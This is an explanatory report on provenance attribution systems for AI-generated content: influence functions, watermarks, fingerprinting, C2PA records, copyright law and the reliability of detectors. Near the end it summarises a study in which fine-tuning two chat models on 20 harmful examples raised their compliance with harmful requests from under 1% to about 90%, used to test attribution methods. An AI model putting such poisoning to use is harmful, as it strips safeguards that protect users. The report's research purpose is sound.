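# Provenance Attribution Systems: Reliability, Misuse and Safeguards

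## What attribution systems claim to show

Provenance is where a piece of content came from and how it was made. A provenance attribution system is a tool for establishing some part of that history. One tool might trace an AI-generated picture back to photographs in the model's training data. Another might find the older recording that a new track reuses, or check which company's software produced a paragraph of text.

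Interest in these tools has grown with generative AI, programs that learn patterns from large collections of existing work and produce new text, images or music. Artists and publishers want to know whose work the programs learned from, and courts have begun to rule on the matter. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites GEMA v. Suno, a case between a German association of composers, lyricists and music publishers and the maker of an AI music generator. The court of first instance found copyright infringement where the model had memorised protected works and reproduced them in its outputs. The judgment was not yet final in October 2026.

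### Four questions about one song

People who ask where a song came from may want to know different things, and so need different tools. Suppose a folk ballad appears on a streaming service under an unfamiliar name. The guitar part sounds a little like a well-known player, the chorus sounds a lot like a 1990s song, and several listeners suspect that software made the whole thing. The guitarist wants to know whether her recordings helped train a model and shaped the ballad. The publisher of the 1990s song wants to know how similar the two choruses are. The streaming service wants to know which generator, if any, produced the file, and a radio producer who would like to play it wants to know who signed it.

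The method relevant to the guitarist is training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output. Its best-known tool is the influence function, a formula that estimates how the output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The result is an influence score, a single number for one training song and one output. In principle, anyone could check the score by retraining the model without the guitarist's recordings and comparing the two versions. Kim and colleagues point out that retraining is rarely feasible at scale, and they consider the estimates too unreliable at present to base royalties on.

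Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, object that a single attribution score does not separate melody from harmony or rhythm, whereas copyright analysis compares these one by one and protects particular expression, not general style. They propose taking the training songs that score highest for a given output and measuring how similar those songs are in each musical aspect, compared with random groups of training songs. If the top-ranked songs share far more harmony than chance would produce, the method probably picked up on harmony. For audio recordings they had to leave melody out, because nobody has a dependable way to extract it from a full mix. This is a serious gap because courts routinely compare melody.

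Influence methods also need access to a model and its training data. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that commercial services do not currently disclose that data. If a person wrote and played the ballad at home, there is no influence score to compute.

Some developers log the recordings a generator uses instead of estimating their influence afterwards. Kim and colleagues built a generator, MixAudio, that accepts only registered recordings as input, with no text prompt, and logs which recording went into which part of the output. The log doesn't show how each recording affected the output, so they also tested this by swapping the inputs. When they replaced the reference recording for an instrument, the new part's similarity in timbre (the colour of the sound) to the replacement rose from 0.63 to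 0.89. Its similarity to the original reference fell from 0.92 to 0.64, about the level of two unrelated clips. Harmony, which the model takes from the accompanying music, hardly changed. This is better evidence than an influence score because the experimenters changed an input and observed the result, though nearly all of them work for Neutune, the company behind the generator. The model could also reproduce training recordings that nobody supplied as input, which the log would not record. The team searched for such cases separately and found few.

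The publisher needs matching, which compares new content with a database of reference works. In the strictest version, fingerprinting, a program computes a short identifier from each file and searches the database for the same identifier or a close one. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), recommends that a person review the hits, partly because two different works can end up with the same identifier. Looser forms of matching rank songs by general resemblance. Both kinds of matching provide evidence that two files are alike, but neither establishes that the ballad's maker, human or machine, ever encountered the 1990s song. Wührl and colleagues similarly note that a text output may resemble a document the model did not rely on in producing it. A rhythm or style of playing can appear in a great many tracks, so that sort of resemblance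 does little to identify a particular source.

The streaming service can look for a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that a provider places in generated content and later detects with a key. Google announced in *A new way to express yourself* that every track from its Gemini app contains one, called SynthID, and users can upload a file to ask whether Google's AI generated it. A positive result is evidence that the ballad, or some of its audio, came from Google's software. A negative result doesn't rule out another company's generator, or a human singer's new recording of a generated song, which would have no watermark. A plain watermark also doesn't show who requested the song or what that person meant to do with it. For high-stakes decisions, Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) advise in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* treating a detection as one piece of evidence, not as proof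 of authorship or intent.

A radio producer checking a recording can look for a signed record, which is metadata about the file's origin sealed with a cryptographic signature. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). If anyone alters the record after signing, the signature fails verification. The producer might learn that a certain label signed this exact file, along with a statement that a named singer recorded it in March. C2PA's specifications cover whether the data belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering, but C2PA disclaims any judgement on whether the data is true. Whether to believe the statement about the singer therefore depends on how far the producer trusts the label. A missing record means little, because many authentic recordings have none and anyone can remove one.

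The ballad might contain Google's watermark, carry a valid signature from a small label, closely resemble the 1990s chorus, and show the most measurable influence from recordings that sound nothing like it. These findings don't obviously agree, but they can all be true at once, and none can substitute for another.

### Why people want the answers

One reason for attribution is consent. A musician who cannot find out whether a company trained on her work cannot refuse or set terms. Wührl and colleagues describe at least 26 deals in which publishers and platforms licensed creators' material without the creators' agreement. A list of the works in the training set is often enough for this purpose, because it lets people object or negotiate even if nobody can measure what each work contributed. Such a list is also the easiest kind of attribution to provide if everyone cooperates. Otherwise, creators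 have to discover the use and prove it themselves.

Giving credit requires more detailed attribution. Some academics, for example, might let a model draw on their papers for free as long as it cites them, and a blogger cannot become known as an expert if nobody sees her name. Credit also matters to readers, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with an essay usually cannot tell when the reply borrows an original idea from an existing text, and may plagiarise without knowing it.

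Companies also differ in how they propose to divide payments among creators. According to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, the startups Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track influence inside the model, while LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide divide money in proportion to each contributor's share of the dataset. The second approach requires no influence score, and neither does a deal that Wührl and colleagues examine between the company ProRata and a collective representing 99% of the Danish news industry. ProRata's service retrieves articles and writes its answers from them, so the company can see which articles were used. According to its website, content partners receive half of revenue. Wührl and colleagues doubt that better measurement alone would get creators a fair price, since large intermediaries would keep their bargaining power.

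Tracing fraud is the least opposed use of attribution systems. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) describes how Michael Smith, a North Carolina man, generated hundreds of thousands of songs with AI and used bots to stream them billions of times. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. In April, TikTok's distribution service, SoundOn, announced that it would use audio fingerprinting to intercept unauthorised uploads before they reach streaming platforms.

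### Independent creation

Copyright is a right against copying, so a person who arrives at the same result without copying does not infringe. Lawyers call this independent creation. The U.S. Copyright Office (2021) defines it as creating a work "without copying from other works", and will register two similar or even identical works if neither author copied expression from the other. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc* (1991), in which Justice O'Connor imagined two poets, each ignorant of the other, who compose identical poems. Neither poem is novel, but both are original, so both poets get a copyright. European law is similar. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025) that a later work infringes only if it reproduces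 creative elements of the earlier one in a recognisable manner, and that a similar independent creation does not infringe. So if the ballad's writer had never heard the 1990s song, she has not infringed under either system, however high the similarity score.

### Overreach

Overreach here means a claim that goes beyond what the signal shows or the law grants, made by someone able to take money, remove work or identify a person. A listener who posts online that the ballad is a rip-off may be wrong, but he can't do any of those things. A publisher who makes the same accusation through a platform's automated system can have the songwriter's income redirected to itself. A publisher who honestly mistakes a match for proof of copying is also overreaching.

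In the *Feist* case, the evidence of origin was conclusive, but the copyright claim failed. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, had planted fictitious entries in its directory to catch anyone who copied it. A directory from Feist, a rival publisher, contained 1,309 listings identical to Rural's, including four of the fictitious ones. Rural lost because the U.S. Supreme Court held that names, towns and telephone numbers in alphabetical order are not original enough for copyright to protect.

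In the case of Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, the error was in treating a match as proof of ownership. In March 2026 somebody using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded videos through Vydia, a music distributor, without making them public, then used them to claim several of Campbell's own YouTube videos through Content ID, the platform's automated matching system. YouTube told her that she was now sharing revenue with the copyright owners of the music in her video of "Darling Corey". The disputed songs are in the public domain, and the rights in her performances were hers. Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, wrote on LinkedIn that the system requires an exact match. He suspected that the claimant had noticed that her recordings were missing from the reference database and had registered them first. If he is right, the software correctly matched two copies of the same recording,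 and the platform paid whoever had registered it. Vydia later released the claims and banned the user, as Music Business Worldwide reported.

*Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* describes creators' complaints about copyright claims that ignore fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying, and about claims used to harass, censor or extort.

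### How often a flag is wrong

Campbell's case involved a misuse of what may have been a correct match, but detectors also make mistakes. Two measures of those mistakes are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that a test flags, while precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A company selling a detector will usually want to talk about the false positive rate, but precision is more useful to a person facing an accusation because it gives the chance that a flag like hers is correct.

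A detector's false positive rate can be very different from the share of its flags that are wrong. Phan and colleagues give the example of a platform that scans a million documents, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, contain a watermark. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 999,000. That makes 900 correct flags and 999 wrong ones, so just over half the flagged documents have no watermark.

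| | Watermarked | Not watermarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 900 divided by 1,899, or 47.4%. More than half of the flags are false, even though the detector wrongly flags only one in a thousand unwatermarked documents. This happens because watermarked text is rare in the collection, so the 999 false flags from 999,000 unwatermarked documents outnumber the 900 correct flags from 1,000 watermarked ones.

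In general, if p is the share of items that contain the watermark, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate, then precision is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). If 10% of the documents in a pile contain a watermark, the same detector's precision rises to 99%. With the original pile and one-tenth the false positive rate, it rises to 90%. Judging how far to trust a flag therefore requires an estimate of how common the watermark is among the items tested, as well as the published false positive rate. For unlabelled text or music on the open internet, that estimate may be little better than a guess.

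The precision an attribution system needs depends on how its results are used. Phan and colleagues argue that an internal flag, a content label, an enforcement action and a legal attribution each call for a different standard of evidence. Suppose the million documents were songs. If the platform labelled every flagged song "AI-generated", 999 labels would be wrong, but the platform could correct them fairly easily. If it removed the songs or withheld their earnings, 999 people would have to prove they had done nothing wrong.

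## How influence functions estimate the effect of training data

The leave-one-out effect of one of the guitarist's recordings is the change in the model's behaviour when a developer retrains it without that recording. Measuring this effect for the whole training set would take one extra training run per recording. At a million dollars a run, scoring a catalogue of a million songs would cost a trillion dollars.

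Influence functions estimate how a model would change without a given training example, using a calculation on the trained model instead of retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how far a single observation could shift an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into modern machine learning. The calculation finds how the model would respond to a slight change in one example's weight, then extrapolates linearly to estimate the effect of removing the example.

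### The formula

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss on an example z, written L(z, θ), measures how badly it predicts that example. Training adjusts the parameters until the average loss over the n training examples is as low as possible. Each example has weight 1/n in this average, so removing one amounts to lowering its weight by 1/n.

Now change the weight of z by a tiny amount ε. Before the change, the average loss was at its lowest point, where the slope is zero. The extra weight adds a slope of ε∇L(z, θ), where the gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss on z rises as each parameter increases. The parameters have to move by some amount Δ to reach a point with zero slope again. For a small move, the slope changes by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves. The two slopes must cancel:

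HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

People usually care less about the parameters than about something the model does, such as the probability it gives to a particular sentence or its loss on a particular test item. Call that quantity f, and call the sentence or test item the query. Multiplying Δ by the gradient of f gives the change in f. Setting ε to −1/n then gives the estimated effect of removing z:

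change in f without z ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

An influence score is this number or a rescaled version of it. Some researchers leave out the 1/n, and some reverse the sign so that a positive score means the example supports the output.

The last factor, the training gradient, gives the direction and strength of z's pull on the parameters. The pull is weak if the model already predicts z well, so unusual examples tend to get larger scores. The first factor, the query gradient, measures how much each parameter affects the output in question. An example that pulls hard only on parameters irrelevant to the query gets a score near zero.

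The inverse Hessian accounts for all the other training data. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the resistance of those data to the removal of a training example z. For a gradient of a given size, removing z has little effect on combinations of parameters that the other data constrain tightly and more effect on those they constrain loosely. Koh and Liang showed why this matters with a simple model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular 7, and every image of a 1 appeared to hurt. With the full formula, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

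Influence functions take less computation than retraining because of the order of multiplication. A researcher multiplies the query gradient by the inverse Hessian once, then multiplies the result by each training gradient. Each additional training example requires one more gradient and one more multiplication.

### Four numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model has a single parameter, its estimate of a typical value. The loss is half the squared error, so training sets the parameter to the mean, 4.

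The influence function uses the gradient at the 10 to estimate the effect of removing it. For half the squared error, the gradient is the estimate minus the data point, which is 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian of this loss is 1 everywhere. The predicted change in the estimate is therefore (1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, which gives a new estimate of 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

For a query at 3, the model's loss is half of (3 − 4)², or 0.5, and the query gradient is 4 − 3 = 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 changes this loss by (1/4) × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, which marks the 10 as harmful to predictions at 3. The true change is zero, because removing the 10 moves the estimate from 4 to 2, which is just as far from 3. The formula also predicts a loss of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which is impossible for a squared error.

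The error has two causes. The formula divides the outlier's pull of 6 by four, but only three numbers remain after the removal, so it should divide by three. It also assumes that the loss at 3 keeps changing at its present rate, but the loss falls to zero when the estimate reaches 3, then rises back to 0.5 when the estimate reaches 2.

This kind of error shrinks as the data grow, because each example then moves the model less. With 100 copies of each of the four numbers, the mean is still 4, and the formula predicts that removing one of the 10s changes the loss at 3 by −0.0150. The true change is −0.0149. Koh and Liang found a similarly close match for a simple digit classifier trained on 55,000 images. If this were the only source of error, influence functions would be more accurate for large language models than for small ones.

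### Fitting the calculation into a large model

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examines models with up to 52 billion parameters. The Hessian of the largest would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. An older method, LiSSA, avoids building the full matrix by iteratively approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and one query gradient. It often needs thousands of steps for each query, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), nobody had previously run influence functions on models with more than hundreds of millions of parameters.

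**Gradient similarity** is the simplest shortcut. It drops the Hessian and multiplies the query gradient by each training gradient. A related method, TracIn, sums these products over several checkpoints saved during training. Both are easy to implement, but they ignore how strongly the other training data constrain the parameters. When Grosse and colleagues ranked training passages by gradient similarity for a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages had no noticeable connection to the query.

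TRAK uses a much smaller version of the Hessian. It treats the model's output as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values, so it needs only first derivatives. It then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which compresses it from one number per parameter to a few thousand or tens of thousands of numbers. The resulting matrix is small enough to invert directly. TRAK averages the scores over several models, and its largest language-model experiment used ten models of about 300 million parameters each. *TRAK* (2023) reports results for image classifiers, language models and a model that pairs images with captions, and notes that the method works only as well as the linear approximation does. Random compression can also introduce error, since it ignores the parts of the Hessian outside the directions it keeps.

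TrackStar adds a normalisation step to this method and scales it to the training of models with 8 billion parameters. It compresses and corrects each gradient, then rescales it to length one, so a passage cannot top every ranking just because its gradient is unusually large. The resulting score measures alignment on a scale from −1 to 1. It can rank training examples but no longer estimates how much the output would change without them, which is the quantity needed to pay creators in proportion to their effect on the output.

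**K-FAC** (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) approximates the Hessian with smaller matrices. It ignores interactions between a neural network's layers, which leaves one matrix per layer. Within each layer, it assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients coming back from the output side, so the layer's matrix splits into two, one for inputs and one for outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a matrix of a trillion entries to two of a million entries each.

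**EK-FAC** corrects part of the error in that second assumption. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one separately. For a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, this takes extra memory of about three times the layer's size. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster when they had several queries. They applied it only to the parts of the network that process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, which hold most of the parameters. They held the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, fixed and accepted that this probably misses some influence.

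Once the Hessian is tractable, most of the remaining computation goes into the training gradients. Computing them for a whole training corpus would cost as much as training the model, which meant millions of dollars for the models of 2023, and the developer would have to repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this. The first used word overlap to pick the 10,000 passages most like the query and scored only those. This takes little compute, but it misses cases where the model learned an idea from a passage in different words. The second compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory at once, then scored them all in a single pass over the training data. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the corpus, at least 10 million passages in most experiments, so the corpus may contain a more influential passage than the top one they found.

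**LoGra** makes the single pass reusable by storing compressed gradients on disk, so the developer can answer each later query with quick multiplications. It compresses the input and output sides of each layer separately, much as K-FAC splits them, and so never has to build the full gradient. The stored gradients take up more disk space as the training set grows, and the compression loses some information. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider this combination of storage and compression the most practical design for large systems. They also warn that after so many modifications it is unclear whether the scores still approximate the leave-one-out effect.

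Influence scores are usually tiny. On the scale Grosse and colleagues use, an influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. They found that values above 0.1, which correspond to a rise of about 11%, were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a passage above 1. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The responses they studied seem to have come from many passages, which makes it hard to name one source for any of them. The scores also describe the model before it was fine-tuned into a chat assistant, so they don't explain why the finished assistant gave one answer over another.

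### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumed that training had reached the lowest point of the average loss, that there was only one such point, and that the loss curved upwards in every direction around it. These conditions hold for some simple models but fail for neural networks.

Suppose we change the four-number example so that the model has two parameters, a and b, and uses their sum as its estimate. Any pair that adds up to 4 is equally good. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss has no curvature in that direction and the Hessian is singular, meaning it has no inverse. Large networks have many such flat directions.

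The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the curvature matrix invertible, but it also holds the parameters close to where they started. In the two-parameter example, removing the 10 lowers the estimate by 2, but the formula predicts a drop of 1.43 with λ = 0.1 and 1.0 with λ = 1. For a large model, nobody has the true answer to guide the choice of λ, and Deng and colleagues cite evidence that too small a value can badly damage accuracy.

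Bayesian influence functions avoid computing the inverse. Researchers sample many sets of parameters close to the trained ones and check whether the loss on a training example and the output of interest tend to move together across the samples. For the four numbers, sampling estimates from a bell curve with mean 4 and variance 1/4 gives the same predicted drop of 1.5 as the formula. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists three limits: a model size of around 3 billion parameters, a training set of 50 million tokens, and the difficulty of choosing the method's settings.

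Flat directions also make a retrained model depend on its starting values. In the two-parameter example, ordinary training that starts at a = 0 and b = 0 ends at 2 and 2, while training that starts at 0 and 2 ends at 1 and 3. Both give an estimate of 4, but in a neural network two such end points can behave differently on new inputs. Random starting values, the order of the data and even hardware rounding all change the result. For one small recording in a huge training set, the difference between two random seeds may be much larger than the effect of the recording, so its leave-one-out effect is better treated as an average over seeds than as a single number. Averaging scores over several models reduces the noise but requires training or storing more models.

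Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, to save money or to keep the model from fitting its training data too closely. If they then remove an example and continue training from the existing parameters, the model changes both because the example is missing and because it gets more training on the remaining data.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts and measured each: retraining from scratch instead of from the trained parameters, damping, unfinished training, the straight-line approximation, and error in computing the inverse. All five were small for simple logistic regression. For neural networks, the first three accounted for most of the gap, across tasks from image classification to a small language model. The straight-line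 approximation, which caused the failure in the four-number example, contributed much less when they removed a single example.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function rather than the effect of retraining from scratch. This function describes roughly how the finished model would change if its developer nudged it to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, influence estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with this quantity and −0.55 with the effect of retraining.

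This helps an engineer looking for mislabelled data, who only needs to know which examples the current model relies on. It helps the guitarist less, because her complaint is about what the company gained by training on her work at all, and she needs a comparison with a model that was never trained on it. The EK-FAC results have the same limitation, since Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against the nudged model and did not examine how well that model reflects the training process. They expect influence functions to miss cases where training reorganises the network's internal workings.

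Examples also act in groups. If the training data contain two nearly identical recordings of a song, removing either one may change almost nothing, because the model can still learn the same thing from the other. Each recording then has a leave-one-out effect near zero, even if removing both would matter a great deal. Adding up individual scores doesn't solve this. In the one-parameter version of the four-number example, removing both the 3 and the 10 lowers the estimate from 4 to 1.5, but the sum of the two influence estimates predicts a drop only half as large, to 2.75.

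*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a correction for interactions between examples and got closer to the true group effects, though for linear models. Another approach, the Shapley value from game theory, averages an example's contribution over every possible subset of the training data. It gives equal credit to interchangeable examples, which makes it attractive for dividing money. An exact calculation requires a training run for each subset, so even 20 contributors would need about a million runs. Deng and colleagues consider it more realistic for a few large groups, such as copyright owners, than for individual works.

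### Following the training run

Some newer methods reconstruct what happened during training instead of assuming that it reached a lowest point of the loss. Suppose training uses a recording at step 500 of 10,000. Leaving it out would slightly change the parameters after that step. Each later step would shrink, stretch or turn that difference, depending on the curvature of the loss at the time. Applying these changes in order gives the difference at the end of training, and the query gradient converts it into a change in the output.

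Following every step of a long training run takes a lot of computation, so SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. It uses EK-FAC to estimate the curvature and requires saved copies of the model from different stages of training. It also averages over the possible orders of the training data, whereas earlier methods of this type follow a single order. MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, differentiates through the training computation. This avoids approximating the Hessian, but the developer has to replay the training run for each output.

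Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, investigated where the errors in such methods come from. They left out MAGIC and focused on SGD-influence, which multiplies the step-by-step changes as described above. They distinguished errors from a formula that doesn't match the real training procedure, errors from approximations in the calculation, and errors from the computer itself, such as rounding, which they found to be small.

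The biggest mismatch was in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. SGD-influence assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the current gradient. Most modern models use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Removing one example therefore also changes the running averages, which alters many later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared both versions with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step and replaying the rest of the run. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true effects, where 1 means the method puts the examples in exactly the right order.

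| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula did better in every setting but was still unreliable at high learning rates, because the larger steps take the model further from the point where the straight-line approximation holds. The errors also build up over the remaining steps, so scores are least reliable for examples the model saw early in a long run. Near the end of training, the method ranked the examples within a step almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on small image networks.

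A musician cannot choose when the model sees her work during training, so two equally influential recordings could get scores that differ greatly in accuracy. Deng and colleagues partly address this with a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. In tests on small image networks, the estimate's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. A developer could report the estimate beside each score, but nobody has yet shown that it works for a language model. The largest model in the analysis had about a billion parameters.

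## How often influence scores find the right training data

To check an attribution method, researchers need cases where they already know which training examples mattered. They usually create these cases by training models with and without particular examples. This is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from text models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

### Retraining without a pattern or a fact

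In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) chose something a model could learn, such as a grammar rule or a country's capital. They trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained it. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences had probably taught the first model those answers. A good attribution method should rank the removed sentences highest.

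The models followed the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one. The team scored about 5 million training sentences by how much more each supported the correct version, then counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern or stated the fact. They tested gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, along with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The table compares the best top-ten precision of any influence method with that of BM25.

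| What the model learned | Example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
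| Facts, from openly licensed text | "Paris is in France", not "Paris is in Germany" | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | As above | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC did best on all four grammar patterns and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

BM25 probably got its perfect score because the two versions of the reflexive sentence differ only in "himself" and "herself". Subtracting one score from the other leaves sentences containing "himself" at the top, which are examples of the pattern. The same subtraction hurt BM25 on facts. Only "France" and "Germany" differ, so a sentence that mentioned France alone scored about as well as one that mentioned France and Paris. BM25 improved a lot when the team ranked sentences by their match with the correct answer only, and the team cites two earlier groups who found BM25 better than influence methods at tracing facts.

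Real attribution would be harder than this test in at least two ways. Someone tracing the source of a song has no incorrect version to subtract. When the team ranked by the correct sentence alone, the results held up fairly well for "there", questions and facts, but not for reflexives or words like "anymore". Relevant sentences were also easier to find in the test on facts, because the pool contained every one the team had identified but only a sample of the rest of the training text.

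It is unclear how far the percentages carry over to bigger models, since the team used one architecture and one random seed. They cite work by Laura Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

### Why many of the misses were relevant

Most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked a grammar pattern were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it links "boy" with "his", which could help a model prefer "himself" to "herself".

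The results for facts were similar. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in its top tens mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues counted only sentences with both names as hits. But single names are far more common in the text than pairs, and they may teach a model which answers are likely. The retraining results also suggest that a model doesn't learn a fact from just one distinct set of sentences. The full model had learned about 660 of the facts that Wikipedia supported, and the model trained without the relevant sentences failed on only 261 of them.

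Other top-ranked sentences look more like errors. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team blames the step that rescales every gradient to the same length, because this gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether indirectly relevant sentences matter. They scored about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences for their influence on 15 grammar patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences among the rest, about 2.5% of the text. Then they retrained the model from the same starting values and compared it with one trained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

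Deleting the high-influence sentences lowered accuracy more for every pattern, in all five starting models. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, with a range from 3.2 to 44.4. Deleting 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result. The high-influence sentences were also largely specific to each pattern, since deleting the evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

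This is good evidence that high scores can pick out training data that affects a model, including data a keyword search would miss. But it covers only large groups of data, and Dai and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that scores predict the size of an effect. The models had only 67 million parameters, and the biggest losses generally came on patterns they had barely learned. In one case, accuracy was 31% before any data was deleted, below the 50% expected from guessing. The checks took 270 training runs.

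The two experiments make it hard to say what counts as a wrong answer. A travel page that often mentions Paris without naming France may have helped a model learn where Paris is. An engineer would want to know that, but the page would not satisfy a reader who asked for the source of the fact.

### Rare examples and misleading resemblance

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) got much worse results in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, on a mixture of ordinary instructions and 20 harmful examples. In Llama 2, the harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.24% to about 90%, whereas ordinary instructions alone raised it only to 0.48%. If the fine-tuned model explains how to commit insider trading, an attribution method ought to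 point to the harmful examples.

The table shows how often each method's top pick was a harmful example. The influence column gives the range across three methods: gradient similarity, LiSSA and another approximation called DataInf. Representation similarity, which doesn't estimate influence, compares the model's internal activations on the output with its activations on each training example.

| Harmful share of the data | Random pick | Influence methods, Llama 2 | Influence methods, Mistral | Representation similarity, both models |
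|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 92.5–95.0% | 82.5–92.5% | 97.5–100% |
| 25% | 25% | 29.2–52.5% | 7.5–35.0% | 97.5–98.3% |
| 8% | 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 10.0–21.2% | 96.0–97.7% |

When 8% of the training examples were harmful, all three influence methods did worse on Llama 2 than random selection. For an answer about insider trading, DataInf ranked advice on recycling paper highest, and the other two ranked an explanation of linear regression highest. One guitarist's recordings would make up much less than 8% of a commercial training set.

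Li and colleagues offer three explanations, the first of which is damping. Fine-tuning of this kind leaves most directions with almost no curvature, so the damping constant outweighs the Hessian and the correction becomes nearly the same in every direction. The influence function then behaves much like gradient similarity, and the two got nearly identical results in several tests. They also found that scores varied during fine-tuning, which makes it hard to know when to compute them.

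Their third argument is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, not behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, with completely different results. This argument seems less convincing, because two parameter changes of equal size can have very different predicted effects if they point in different directions.

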